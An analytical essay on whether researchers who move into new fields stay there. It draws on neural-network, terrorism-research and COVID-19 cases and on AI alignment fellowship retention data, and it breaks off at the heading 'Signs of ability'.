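The evidence suggests that changing fields does not offset a higher risk of failure with a higher chance of great success. In Hill and colleagues' data, the papers closest to a scientist's earlier work were three to seven times as likely as the most distant ones to pass the highest citation thresholds, from the top 10% to the top 0.1%. The doctoral students who changed subject were no more likely than others to have exceptional publication records. An outsider's success therefore seems to depend more on unusual ability, or on a method the field lacks, than on coming from elsewhere.

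Physicists who enter a new field and stick with it tend to attract more citations than they did before, according to research by Tao Jia and colleagues described in Physics Today's *The impact of switching research fields*. It would be a mistake to promise a recruit the same improvement, because this result leaves out anyone who went back to their old field, and physicists whose first papers in the new field went badly had good reason to go back.

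## Who stayed in earlier new fields

Young fields rarely keep a record of who has worked in them, so people who try one and go back to their old field are easy to overlook. A few researchers have counted them from publications, as in terrorism research, or asked scientists about their plans, as in neural networks. Their figures are about staying in the field, and show little about whether the people who stayed did good work.

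### Neural networks in 1990

A neural network learns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Researchers in the 1960s had high hopes for a simple version called the perceptron, until leading figures in artificial intelligence argued that the idea was fundamentally flawed. By the early 1970s, perhaps a few hundred people worldwide still worked on neural networks. The field recovered in the 1980s, partly because researchers began using networks with several layers, and it had several thousand members by the end of the decade. Many more of them had joined once the subject was respectable than when it was disreputable.

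Rappa and Debackere (1991), in *The Role of Students in Pioneering New Fields of Science and Technology*, compared the two groups. They searched books, journals and conference proceedings from 1988 and 1989, found more than 3,000 researchers, and had exact addresses for 2,037 of them in 35 countries. In February 1990 they posted a twelve-page questionnaire, and 720 people replied, 38.4% of those who presumably received it. Respondents resembled the full mailing list in country, discipline and type of institution. Rappa and Debackere classed the earliest quarter of entrants as pioneers, using a cut-off date based on the field's history and the pattern of entry.

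Respondents rated how much various considerations had influenced their decision to enter the field. Pioneers gave more weight than later entrants to the intellectual appeal of neural networks, and less to funding, recognition from peers, the opinions of leading researchers, the successes of others, and the field's size and growth rate. *An Analysis of Entry and Persistence Among Scientists in an Emerging Field* (Rappa and Debackere, 1995), a later paper on the same survey, reports that early and late entrants still differed after allowing for cohort and experience.

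Pioneers also expected to stay much longer than later entrants. Rappa and Debackere asked the academics among their respondents how long they would be willing to continue if the field kept progressing at its current rate. Pioneers typically planned to continue for more than ten years, and later entrants for two to five. Two to five years is about the length of a doctorate or a research grant, so many later entrants may have been planning only to finish what they had started.

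This evidence seems to support hiring people who took up a problem before it was fashionable, but it has two serious weaknesses. First, the respondents were only reporting plans. It is easy to tick a box for ten years on a questionnaire, and Rappa and Debackere did not observe what anyone did next. Neural networks fell out of favour again later in the 1990s, so following the pioneers through that period would have been an excellent test of their resolve. Second, as Rappa and Debackere acknowledge, the pioneers were explaining their motives for decisions they had made years earlier. People whose unpopular choice has just been vindicated may well remember making it for love of the ideas, even if they had other reasons at the time.

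The other weakness is that the sample included only people who had published on neural networks in 1988 or 1989, so it missed early entrants who had already left. Suppose 100 people entered in 1975 and another 100 in 1988, and each group started with 30 people who were devoted to the subject and 70 who had a passing interest. Each year, 3% of the devoted and 20% of the others leave. By 1990, about 19 devoted people and two or three of the others remain from the first group, so nearly 90% of those remaining are devoted. In the second group, only 39% are. A survey would find that early entrants were far more committed, even though the two groups started out identical. Controlling for age and experience would not fix this, because the people who had left would still be missing from the sample.

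This sorting can still help an employer when an applicant has already been in a field for fifteen years. But the survey can't show that people who enter a field early are more devoted when they arrive. An applicant who joined a new line of alignment research six months ago, before anyone else cared about it, has not yet gone through the sorting that the neural network pioneers did.

Rappa and Debackere asked respondents what would weaken their interest in working on neural networks. The pioneers' answers differed from the others' on all but two of a dozen items. The exceptions were a rise in the cost of research and a decline in the subject's intellectual interest. Pioneers were less easily swayed by their colleagues, but there was no sign that they would put up with boredom any better than the others. An alignment researcher who joined early for the ideas might still leave once the work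 consisted of running the same safety tests on each new model.

### Students and company researchers

A new field might do best to recruit students, since they have no reputation to lose and have not spent years defending a rival theory. Nearly 70% of the neural network pioneers were students when they started, compared with about 40% of later entrants. When Rappa and Debackere looked only at 377 people working in academic institutions, the gap narrowed to nearly 70% against 54%.

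Retirement may also explain some of this gap. Pioneers who started after finishing their degrees were on average 34 when they entered, ten years older than the student pioneers, so more of them would have retired by 1990, leaving fewer to answer. Rappa and Debackere raise this possibility and say that only a study following people over time could settle it.

Among later entrants, there was no detectable difference between how long current students and people who already had their degrees planned to stay. Their reasons for entering were also similar, except that students worried less about money. On this evidence, there is little reason to expect students recruited by a fellowship in a popular field to be more attached to the field because they started young. Pioneers reported about as much encouragement from supervisors and colleagues as later entrants did, so they don't seem to have been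 lone rebels.

The survey gives only a hint about ability. Student pioneers were more likely than later students to have been at highly ranked American research universities, and pioneers in general were less likely to have chosen neural networks because they lacked other promising topics. But university prestige is a crude measure of research ability, and Rappa and Debackere did not compare the quality of anyone's work.

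In *Institutional variations in problem choice and persistence among scientists*, Debackere and Rappa (1994) found that academic respondents showed the pioneers' characteristics more clearly than respondents in industrial or government laboratories. The likely reason is that professors choose their own topics, while a company researcher may enter a field because a manager started a project and leave it because another manager cancelled it. Much alignment research takes place in companies, where a researcher's past topics are therefore weaker evidence of what they care about.

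### Cochlear implants

A cochlear implant gives some deaf people a sense of hearing by electrically stimulating the auditory nerve. In *On the Persistence of Researchers in Technological Development*, Garud and Rappa (1995) used publications to measure how long researchers kept contributing to the device's development, and tested several factors that might affect whether they continued. Publications record what researchers did rather than what they planned, and they include people who soon left, whom the neural network survey necessarily missed.

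Models for testing such factors usually start with a baseline exit rate, which varies with the time someone has spent in the field, and multiply it by *e*^(*βx*) for each other variable, where *x* is the variable's value and *β* is a coefficient estimated from the data. If *β* is 0.2, each extra unit of *x* raises the exit rate by 22%, and if *β* is −0.2, it lowers the rate by 18%. A positive coefficient therefore means that people leave sooner, though readers of a paper about persistence could easily assume the opposite.

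As other scientists come to accept alignment as worth working on, its recruits could stay longer or leave sooner. Acceptance brings jobs and grants, which should help people stay. But it also attracts people who care about jobs and grants, and evidence from later entrants to neural networks suggests that such people plan to leave sooner. A study of one field can't easily separate these effects, because acceptance changes for everyone in the field at once, along with other things such as how well the technology works.

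Publication records leave out company researchers who develop a device without writing about it. In *Technological progress and the duration of contribution spans*, Rappa, Debackere and Garud applied survival analysis to two chemical fields and counted inventors as well as authors, which should include some of these people. They studied whether how long people keep contributing depends on how fast a technology advances. Alignment has no close equivalent of a patent, so the same method would not find researchers whose companies keep their results private.

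### Terrorism research

Terrorism research is a closer parallel to alignment in one respect, because a public sense of danger brought in both money and people from other subjects. Phillips (2021), in *How Did 9/11 Affect Terrorism Research?*, counted articles with "terrorism" or "terrorist" in the title. There were about 39 a year in the decade before the September 2001 attacks and 283 a year in the decade after. Psychologists replaced political scientists as the largest group of researchers for about ten years, and work on health and medicine increased sharply.

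Few authors who wrote about terrorism kept working on it. Gordon's *Transient and continuant authors in a research field* (2007) compared four lists of the most prolific terrorism authors, drawn up at different times, and sorted the names into the same four types that Price and Gürsey used. Gordon found that a few people contributed continuously and many were mainly interested in another discipline. Most of the literature came from "one-timers", who wrote an article or two and moved on. Lists of prolific authors are an awkward way to study who stays, since they leave out nearly all one-timers by design, and someone who drops off a list may still be publishing.

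Schuurman (2018), in *Research on Terrorism, 2007–2016*, counted authors in nine specialist journals. Of the 2,097 people who wrote at least one research article or similar piece, 1,569 (74.8%) wrote exactly one, 279 wrote two, and 97 wrote five or more. The count somewhat overstates how many people gave up, because an author whose first article appeared in 2016 had no time to write a second, and one who published in 2006 and again in 2007 would be counted as having written only one.

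Schuurman compared the 74.8% with the 83% that Andrew Silke had found for the 1990s, and concluded that progress had been slow. But Schuurman describes Silke's figure as the share of papers by one-time contributors, while the newer figure is a share of authors. These shares can differ widely, since regular contributors write more papers each. The authors in Schuurman's count had at least 3,124 authorships between them, and one-timers accounted for at most half of these. If Silke's figure really was a share of papers, the field had come to depend on one-timers much less than the comparison suggests.

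*Who Are the Terrorism Researchers?* (Phillips, 2025), the latest and broadest count, searched an index of more than 21,000 journals for 1970 to 2019 and found 9,986 author names, some of them duplicates. More than 8,000 people, or about 82%, had written one article, and 1,723 had written two or more. The share of one-time authors is higher than Schuurman's, even though authors had up to fifty years to write again. This is probably because the search covered every kind of journal, including medical ones, where a doctor might describe treating the victims of one bombing and never return to the subject.

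Phillips found that repeat authors were active for an average of about six years, from their first article to their last. If each one-time author is counted as active for one year, the average for all authors is just under two years. Most repeat authors had written only two articles, and only slightly more than 200 had written at least five. At the other extreme, the economist Todd Sandler had written 60.

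Some scholars who seemed to leave the field had probably only changed their vocabulary. Articles on "radicalization" became more common from around 2010, and articles on "violent extremism" after about 2015, when the American government had begun to favour the term. A scholar who switched to these terms could have continued the same research but disappeared from Phillips's data. Schuurman's method avoids this problem by counting everything in the nine journals, whatever its title, but it misses people who move to other journals. Alignment researchers are similarly hard to track, because they may describe the same work as alignment, safety or interpretability depending on who funds it.

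The field's output stayed high for the two decades after 2001, which means that newcomers kept replacing the people who left. Phillips contrasts this with a smaller surge from 2015 to 2018, when Islamic State was prominent. That surge faded quickly, probably because the American government had turned its attention and money elsewhere.

Gordon argued that this turnover harms a new field more than an old one. An established discipline may gain fresh topics from visitors, but a young one needs people who stay long enough to build theories and correct one another. Schuurman agreed that transient authors were a serious obstacle. Yet over the decade Schuurman studied, the share of articles using first-hand evidence rose from 48% to almost 60%, and the share using statistics rose from 17% to 28%. Terrorism research evidently improved its methods even though most of its authors were one-timers. It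 might have improved faster with fewer of them, but Schuurman did not compare the work of one-time and regular authors, so the figures don't show which group was responsible.

### The phage group

Phages are viruses that infect bacteria. In the 1940s a small group of scientists began using them to study how genes work, and helped to found molecular biology. One of the group's leaders, Max Delbrück, was a physicist who had moved into biology. At the end of 1940 he met Salvador Luria, a recent refugee from Italy. Luria later remarked that they were "probably the only two people interested in phage" as a way to study genes, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993). Delbrück's one recruit at Vanderbilt University was A. H. Doermann, who had just finished a doctorate on the genetics of a bread mould and went on to become a prominent phage researcher.

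Scientists could leave the group and still work on its problem. James Watson wrote a doctorate on phages under Luria, then moved to Cambridge and worked out the structure of DNA with Francis Crick. He was still trying to find out what genes are, and had concluded that the answer lay in chemistry, but someone counting phage papers would think he was drifting away. Similarly, an alignment researcher who switches from testing chatbots for deception to studying the mathematics of how networks learn could be pursuing the same problem by another method, or could be losing interest in it.

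### Scientists who took up COVID-19

The pandemic drew in more scientists, and drew them in faster, than any of these fields. The Publication Plan's *Long COVID* (2022) describes two surveys of scientists in the United States and Europe, the second in January 2021. A third of respondents had worked on research related to COVID-19 during 2020. Kellogg Insight's *How Has Covid-19 Shaped Scientists—and the Future of Science?* mentions economists, engineers and education researchers among those who came from outside medicine.

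These surveys took place too early to show who stayed, but they give some reason to expect that many people did not. The share of scientists who started no new research projects rose from 9% in 2019 to 27% in 2020, so the pandemic disrupted ordinary work while it created a new subject to study. By January 2021, scientists' research hours were almost back to normal, and anyone who had taken up COVID-19 because their own laboratory was closed could have returned to their earlier work.

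In a piece for the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, Thiel (2021) quotes a virologist who had studied flaviviruses, the family that includes dengue and Zika, until the pandemic reached Italy. He helped to characterise the genome of the new coronavirus there, then moved from Trieste to Hamburg and went back to flaviviruses. His old laboratory carried on with the coronavirus work without him. We can't tell from one case how common this was, but it shows that a laboratory can stay in a field after the people who took it there leave.

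Measuring persistence properly would require following everyone who first published on COVID-19 in 2020 and checking what they were publishing five years later. It would also require adjusting for the fall in demand for COVID-19 research. A scientist who stopped modelling infections when the emergency ended may have stopped because the work was done, and few people expect the work on alignment to be done soon.

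### How far these cases apply to recruits

Terrorism research may have so many one-time authors partly because a single paper is easy to write. A political scientist needs only a library to write about terrorism, whereas research on cochlear implants may take equipment, patients and surgeons. People who have gone to that trouble have more reason to continue. Kinds of alignment work probably differ in the same way. Someone with a laptop can write an essay on alignment theory in a month, and many such authors will never write another.

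Most one-time authors were also never recruits. Nobody hired them to work on terrorism or gave them a year of training, and many never thought they had joined the field. Their exit rates are therefore too pessimistic a guide to someone who quits a job to take one in alignment. Repeat authors are a better comparison. The six-year average that Phillips found for them is a little low because some of them are still working, but it also leaves out anyone who meant to stay and gave up after one article, which pushes it up. It also comes from a single field, so it is only a rough starting guess for a serious recruit, though a more sensible one than two years or a whole career.

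There is less evidence about which people will stay. People who entered neural networks early planned to stay longer, but nobody checked whether they did. Students could not be distinguished from graduates. Neither the neural network survey nor the counts of people publishing on terrorism measured ability well enough to test whether the best scientists stay longer than others, so this evidence does not settle whether an employer should prefer a committed applicant or a brilliant one.

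Staying is also not always good for a scientist or a field. The people who kept working on neural networks through the 1970s look wise because the field recovered. When AlexNet, a neural network for recognising images, succeeded in 2012, other machine learning researchers were left with years of experience in methods that were going out of date. Bao and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, traced twenty years of work by more than 5,000 scientists active in leading machine learning venues in the decade before AlexNet. They argue that persistence can become a liability when a field changes this fast. An alignment group should want people who will stay with the problem but give up a method that has stopped working, as neural network researchers did when they moved from single-layer perceptrons to networks with several layers.

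## How many recruits have stayed in AI alignment

Most figures on whether people stay in alignment come from fellowships, which use them to attract applicants and donors. They usually claim that about 80% of their alumni work in AI safety. AI safety also includes policy and security work, so a fellow who gave up alignment research to write AI policy would count as having stayed. The figure also doesn't measure the quality of alumni's work.

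### The newest figures

MATS told applicants for its autumn 2026 programme that it had 527 alumni, and that 80% of those who graduated before 2025 were working in AI safety or security. Leaving out recent graduates makes the figure more useful, because over 80% of fellows now get a funded extension of six to twelve months and don't need a job straight away. But MATS didn't explain how it traced alumni or what it counted as safety work.

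MATS has given the same percentage for other groups. When recruiting for summer 2026, it said that about 80% of alumni, with no cut-off date, were still working in the field. Around the start of 2026, its co-executive director, Ryan Kidd, said on a podcast that 80% of all 446 fellows had gone on to permanent jobs in AI safety, though some of these were independent researchers living on grants (The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*). Kidd's figure, as he worded it, would include a fellow who joined an alignment team in 2023 and left for a bank in 2025, but the figure in the recruitment posts would not.

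If the newest figure is right, fellows leave slowly. If they had all started out in AI safety and had graduated two and a half years earlier on average, losing 20% of them would mean an exit rate of about 9% a year. That is roughly half the rate Fujiwara found among astronomers at Japanese institutions. The comparison favors MATS, because astronomers counted as having left once they stopped publishing, while fellows counted as having stayed if they had a job anywhere in a broad field.

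Christopher Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go* also gives a figure of about 80%, based on the public profiles of 647 current and former fellows of nine programmes, including MATS and several that specialise in AI policy. Clay worked out the percentage quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement of what counted as AI safety, and warned readers to treat it as a rough indication. Some of the 647 were still on a fellowship, so they had not yet had a chance to leave. Another 72 had gone on to a second fellowship. They were still in the field, but some may have taken the second fellowship because they couldn't find a lasting job.

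Clay found only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and he thought these were between a third and a half of all alumni. He had 218 profiles for MATS, which claimed 446 alumni. One reader suggested that people who had left AI would be less likely to list a fellowship their new colleagues had never heard of, which would make the 80% too high. Senior researchers might also remove it to avoid unsolicited messages, but the reader thought this explanation less likely. Clay did not establish how many alumni were still in the field one, two or three years after finishing, which is what an employer would most like to know.

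MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies, but its analysis gives conflicting figures for the share working at AI safety organisations. The written summary gives 50–80% or more, depending on the cohort, while the table, which covers 106 of the respondents, gives 83–100%. The table's rows add up to about 101 people at AI safety organisations and 86 at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Someone on a safety team at Anthropic could belong in both columns, but it is hard to believe that four in five respondents worked at frontier labs. The table lists all four respondents from the spring 2024 extension as working at one, but when MATS followed up 18 people from that extension in late 2024, it found nobody who had clearly succeeded in a plan to join one. The four may have joined later, but a mistake in coding the answers seems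 more likely.

The lower range is therefore safer, but it is probably still too high. MATS called the survey results an upper bound because engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply. About a third of the people in the table also came from the eighth cohort, which started in summer 2025, so they had little time to leave.

### Alumni who do not reply

An earlier MATS survey is more informative because its response rate is known. In 2024, 72 alumni of the first four MATS programmes (winter 2021–22 to summer 2023) responded, or 46% of those who had taken part. Of the 72, 78% were doing alignment work, 49% in a job or internship and 29% as independent researchers.

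The true share depends on the people who didn't reply. If a fraction *r* of alumni respond, and a share *p* of respondents and *q* of non-respondents have stayed, then the share of all alumni who have stayed is *rp* + (1 − *r*)*q*. For the 2024 survey, that is 0.46 × 0.78 + 0.54*q*, which ranges from 36% if none of the non-respondents had stayed to 90% if all of them had. The same calculation works for Clay's profiles and for the follow-up of the spring 2024 extension, which reached half of the extension's 36 participants.

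| Group | Share of alumni covered | Share of those still in the field | If nobody else stayed | If everybody else stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS alumni, 2024 | 46% | 78% | 36% | 90% |
| MATS spring 2024 extension, five months on | 50% | 61% (full-time) | 31% | 81% |
| Clay's nine fellowships | 33–50% | About 80% | 27–40% | 90–93% |

Neither extreme is plausible. Some alumni ignore surveys because they are busy doing alignment research, and others because they have lost interest in the field. If non-respondents in 2024 had stayed half as often as respondents, the overall share would be 57%, which seems a reasonable pessimistic estimate. An overall share of 80% would require about 82% of non-respondents to have stayed, slightly more than among respondents. MATS's recent figure therefore looks optimistic as a measure of alignment work, though it could still be right for AI safety and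 security as a whole. MATS also said in 2024 that it was looking up where every alumnus worked. If the recent figure comes from that search, non-response is less of a problem, but the definition of safety work matters even more.

In the same survey, 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or since the programme, most often as a post on LessWrong. Counting publications would therefore have missed some people who said they were doing alignment work, and it would have included anyone who wrote one post during the fellowship and then left. Neither publication counts nor self-reports show whether the research was good.

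### Other programmes

MATS is unusually open about its data. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited 17 training programmes in 2026 for *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, and found that only two had published a response rate for the survey behind their claims. The most impressive percentages tended to come with the least detail. LASR Labs, a research programme, stated in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security. Talos, a fellowship in AI governance, gave a figure of 70% in an appeal for donations and published the numbers behind it, 58 of 83. BlueDot reported that 25% of its graduates found "impactful roles" within six months, without defining the term.

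BlueDot's percentage is low because it mainly runs short courses for beginners. An older and fuller analysis, BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact*, followed up all 342 people accepted onto one course, using online searches supplemented by a survey in January 2024. When they applied, 18 were working on AI safety, and about two years later 123 were, or 36%. This mostly measures how many people entered the field. BlueDot counted 105 of the 123 as newcomers, which implies that all 18 of the original group had stayed. However, it seems to have reached 105 by subtracting 18 from 123, which would hide anyone who had left.

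Of the 105 newcomers from BlueDot's course, 85 had said when applying that they wanted to work in AI safety, and 20 had expressed no such interest, so people can evidently enter the field without having planned to. But BlueDot didn't report how many of the participants who didn't enter the field had also wanted to, so we can't tell from these figures how well stated interest predicted who would enter.

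Anthropic reported in 2026 that over 35% of past participants in its fellowship had joined the company to work full-time on AI safety, and that many more had gone to do so elsewhere. The programme has had more than 200 fellows. This shows that a fellowship can serve as a long job interview, but the programme began only in early 2025, so it is too soon to know how long these recruits will stay.

Reviewing this evidence in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), Weronika Żurek doubted that much more than 80% of fellows stayed in the field across all late-stage fellowships, meaning those that could lead directly into a job. Żurek thought the share might be lower, because MATS is prestigious and its alumni probably find jobs more easily than most, and because short or remote programmes may give people less reason to stay. Żurek also expected a fellowship that admitted many people without a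 strong commitment to the field to lose more of them, although it would have more opportunity to change its fellows' careers.

### Leaving because there is no job

Some fellows leave because they can't find paid work in the field. The clearest evidence comes from MATS's follow-up of the spring 2024 extension, four months in which fellows continued research they had begun in the main programme. Five months after it ended, 11 of the 18 respondents were working full-time on AI safety, four were doing some safety-related work, and three had no paid position. One person had taken a technical job outside safety at a frontier lab. In this small sample, unemployment was a bigger problem than fellows leaving for capabilities work.

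Lack of motivation probably doesn't explain most of these cases. To join the extension, fellows needed a mentor's endorsement, a research plan that reviewers approved and, usually, a grant they had won themselves. Nearly all of those who described their plans at the end hoped to join an existing safety organisation. MATS attributed the unemployment partly to too few posts for the researchers who wanted them, and partly to fellows' lack of experience or a backup plan. Fellows from outside the United States also worried about visas, and some had no research community near home.

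Independent researchers are at particular risk of having to leave, because they can stay only as long as someone renews their grants. They made up 29% of respondents to the 2024 alumni survey. If all their grants had ended and none of them had found a job, the share doing alignment work would have fallen from 78% to 49%, even if nobody had lost interest. One respondent had spent years applying for any AI safety job that suited their circumstances, and had found short-term grants too stressful to continue. Another had a postdoctoral post on other subjects and thought about alignment in their spare time. An employer reading this person's CV might conclude that they had given up on the field, although a job offer could bring them straight back.

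Companies can also end a researcher's alignment work by dissolving a team or dismissing its members. A survey that covers only current work will count these people as having left if they answer it before finding another alignment job. They may also leave alignment for good if the only offers they get quickly are for capabilities work.

A group that can guarantee several years of employment needs to know how many people leave by choice. Suppose 100 recruits start in alignment, and in each of the next two years five quit because they prefer something else and ten lose their jobs or grants. The retention rate is then 70%. To estimate how many would have stayed with secure jobs, we can treat the records of people who lost theirs as ending at that point, as a Kaplan–Meier estimate does for researchers who are still active. In the first year 5 of 100 quit, and in the second 5 of the remaining 85,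 so the share who would have stayed is 0.95 × 0.94, or 89%. This generously assumes that the people who lost their jobs were no more likely than the others to quit, though a researcher who is losing interest may also apply for fewer grants. Still, a nonprofit with secure funding should expect higher retention than in the fellowship figures.

### Moves to capabilities work

Few alumni report that they have moved to capabilities work. In the 2024 survey, one of the 72 respondents (1.4%) did. MATS first published 7%, but corrected it because two of the five people it had counted fell outside the study period and two others had replied too late to be included. Clay roughly estimated that 4.5% of the fellows in his dataset, around thirty people, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. He had no precise definition for this figure either, and it may overstate moves to capabilities work,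 since frontier labs also employ people in jobs such as policy and computer security. Self-reports may understate these moves, because someone who has joined a pretraining team may be reluctant to tell the fellowship that trained them to make AI safer.

Three MATS alumni from this period ticked the box for capabilities work, and MATS published their descriptions of what they did. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team. Another did "alignment and pretraining" there. The third was at a start-up incubator, working on companies meant to improve AI safety. Only the first description is clearly of capabilities work, and even that person may have believed they were helping with safety.

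The argument for such a move is that a company that cares about safety needs good models. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that customers might accept a slightly weaker model if it were safer, and that once such a model existed, other companies would have no excuse for neglecting safety. On this view, someone who improves pretraining at the more careful company is making its safer models competitive. But Kidd thought the companies' main motive was to make money, and called the current race between them reckless.

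Even experts disagree about which work helps alignment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, came partly from researchers concerned about safety and helped make ChatGPT possible. Kidd was evenly divided on whether it had advanced capabilities unnecessarily. A survey can't settle such questions, but an employer can use one to ask former fellows what they do each day, and count work meant to make models more capable as an exit from alignment, whatever the person hopes will come of it. The employer should record people's reasons separately, because someone who joined a pretraining team to help with safety may be easier to recruit back than someone who joined for the money.

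### Established academics

These figures mainly describe people near the start of their careers. Kidd gave the median age of MATS fellows as 27, and said that about 15% already had a doctorate and 20% had no degree yet. The retention figures are therefore a poor guide to whether a tenured physicist would stay. A professor has an old field to return to, but is also less likely to be forced out of alignment, because a professor's salary doesn't depend on the next alignment grant.

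PIBBSS, a fellowship for people who have or nearly have a doctorate, would be a closer comparison. Clay's dataset includes 31 of its alumni, but he published only a combined retention estimate for all nine programmes. MATS has considered a residency of one to two years for senior researchers. Such a residency would eventually provide better evidence.

Grants to academics are a more direct test. The Future of Life Institute in 2015, and later OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, offered researchers money to work on safety or alignment problems without leaving their universities. The 2015 grants are the most useful for measuring whether recipients kept publishing on these problems after the money ran out, and what share of their work it made up, because more than a decade has passed. Myers found that biomedical scientists who won targeted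 grants drifted back to their old topics within about five years, which gives some reason for pessimism.

Some recipients probably already wanted to work on the problem and applied because someone was finally willing to pay them to do it, so the grants shouldn't get credit for everyone who stayed.

### Whether fellowships make people stay

The same doubt applies to fellowships. In the 2024 survey, 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters argued that people this keen might well have entered alignment research anyway, in which case a high retention rate mostly reflects whom MATS chose. None of the 17 programmes in the audit had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part. Kidd replied that MATS aims mainly to get talented people into the field faster, and that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, had evaluated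 the programme in detail without publishing the results. ML4Good, a training programme outside the audit, responded by publishing its own impact assessment, which also lacked a comparison group.

Thomas-Walters proposed comparing applicants whom a fellowship narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected, since much of the difference between them is chance. Researchers could check eighteen months later who was working full-time on AI safety. If 75% of the accepted group and 60% of the rejected group were, the fellowship would have raised the share by 15 percentage points, and selection could not explain the gap. A large gap would suggest that spending time in the field makes people more likely to stay, which would support hiring able outsiders.

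The comparison would have weaknesses. Most cohorts are too small to study on their own, so several programmes would have to pool their records, and they would need past applicants' permission or another legal basis for using the data. Rejected applicants often join a different fellowship, which would make each programme look less effective than it is. The result would also apply only to people near the cut-off. Someone who helped select participants for ML4Good said that the programme existed mostly for the best three people in a group of fifteen, and that nobody comparable to them would be among the rejected.

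Another commenter suggested choosing at random among the strongest applicants for one round. Kidd objected that mentors volunteer their time and want to pick their own fellows, and that every cohort matters because human-level AI may be only a few years away. Thomas-Walters answered that a study of past applicants wouldn't require MATS to change whom it selects. There would be plenty of people to follow, since about 2,200 applied for the summer 2026 programme, around 600 reached the final stage, and MATS made about 120 offers.

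## What an application reveals about later work and staying

MATS (2026) studied those 2,200 applications, together with records from earlier cohorts, to find out which parts of an application are worth reading. It compared what applicants submitted with whether mentors wanted them, how mentors rated the ones who got in, and whether they published afterwards. It did not test whether anything in an application predicts who stays in alignment, and a fellow could do well on all three measures and still leave the field within a year.

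### Measuring how well a signal predicts

In an invented example, eight applicants take a test, a group hires all of them, and a year later it rates their work.

| Applicant | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Rating after a year | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 7 |

If a rating of 5 or more counts as good work, C, E, G and H did good work and the other four did not. Pairing each good worker with each poor one gives 16 pairs, and the good worker had the higher test score in 13 of them. This share, 0.81, is called the AUC (area under the curve). A test no better than a coin toss has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

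The correlation between test scores and ratings is 0.67. Squaring it gives the explained variance, 44%, which means that squared errors are 44% smaller when you predict ratings from the test than when you guess the average for everyone. Explained variance can make a test sound more accurate than it is, because a test that explains 25% of the variation reduces the typical error by only 13%.

Now suppose the group had hired only the four people with the highest scores. Their average rating is 6.25, compared with 4.5 for all eight, so the test was useful. But among those four the correlation is −0.08, and anyone who looked only at the people hired would conclude that the test was worthless. This problem, called range restriction, affects nearly every study of hiring, because employers have no ratings for the people they rejected.

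### How far to trust the MATS analysis

The analysis is a set of web pages with no named author, dated 10 May 2026. It contains 31 analyses, many of them on fewer than a hundred people, with no overall correction for the number of tests. Even if no signal worked, 31 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce one or two false positives on average, and many of the pages run several tests each. MATS instead relies on whether a result recurs in different cohorts, which is a sensible safeguard, but it could check only a few results this way.

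The text also doesn't always match the tables. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* says applications explain less than 25% of the variation in mentors' ratings, but its table gives 34% and 26% for two of the three cohorts. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* lists 37 and 58 fellows in two cohorts for the same analysis, while the detailed page lists 57 and 67. These errors don't overturn the main findings, but they are a reason to use the tables and ignore small differences.

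### Signs of commitment

MATS asked applicants to rank risks from AI and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference ranking. Of the fifth of applicants whose answers matched least, 3.8% were on at least one mentor's list of people they wanted, compared with 15.1% of the fifth whose answers matched most. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports an AUC of 0.646 (95% confidence interval 0.607 to 0.688), which means that if you picked one applicant whom mentors wanted and one whom they didn't, the wanted applicant's answer would have matched more closely about 65% of the time.

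In MATS's own data, the score still had an AUC of 0.612 among finalists for empirical research, retaining about three quarters of its advantage over chance. This suggests that the score was still predictive at the final stage, contrary to MATS's conclusion that it was useful mainly before that stage and added little afterwards.

It is less clear what the score measures. Someone who has read the field's forums for a month will know roughly which answer MATS expects, and so will someone faking motivation. An applicant who has thought about AI risk for years and reached an unusual conclusion will score badly. Mentors may also prefer people who think as they do, in which case the score would predict selection without measuring commitment. Chris Ackerman argued in a memo that MATS should filter more aggressively for concern about AI safety, but this result only weakly supports doing so.

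Counting an applicant's past safety activities, such as courses and research programmes, was nearly useless for prediction, with an AUC of 0.525. By this measure, an applicant who had done one serious research project could look the same as one who had tried three superficial courses. MATS proposes instead asking applicants what they have built, published or contributed. It couldn't check which activities mattered because a fault in the application form had swapped the follow-up questions about courses with those about research programmes.

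Years of involvement had a somewhat higher AUC, 0.597, than agreement about risks. But only 1,235 applicants gave an answer that MATS could use, and the two confidence intervals overlap, so it is hard to tell which is the better signal. Years are also a crude measure, because someone who read a book on AI risk in 2021 and attended a conference in 2025 could truthfully claim four years.

Applying again after a rejection seems a more direct sign of determination. MATS found that returning applicants did better than first-timers, mainly because more of them got through the early stages. They may have been more determined or simply had another year to improve. MATS hasn't yet separated these explanations.

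MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that 19.6% of the 250 applicants with a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation ended up on a mentor's list, compared with 7.2% of all other applicants. Applicants gave references only at the second stage, so the comparison group includes 412 people with no reference on file, most of whom had probably failed before then. Excluding them raises the comparison figure to about 9%. The gap is still large, but reviewers may be responding to a familiar name on the form.

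The same kind of reference was much less informative about fellows' work. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* looked at 86 fellows in the ninth cohort. Mentors gave those with a safety referee an average of 7.65 out of ten, and the others 7.31. Once MATS accounted for reviewers' scores of the applications, which included a score for motivation, knowing whether a fellow had a safety referee did not help predict the mentors' ratings. Mentors rated fellows with a referee from academic machine learning about half a point lower than the others, even though applicants with such referees were more likely than average to be selected the following summer. That reversal may be due to chance, since there were so few fellows.

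### Signs of ability

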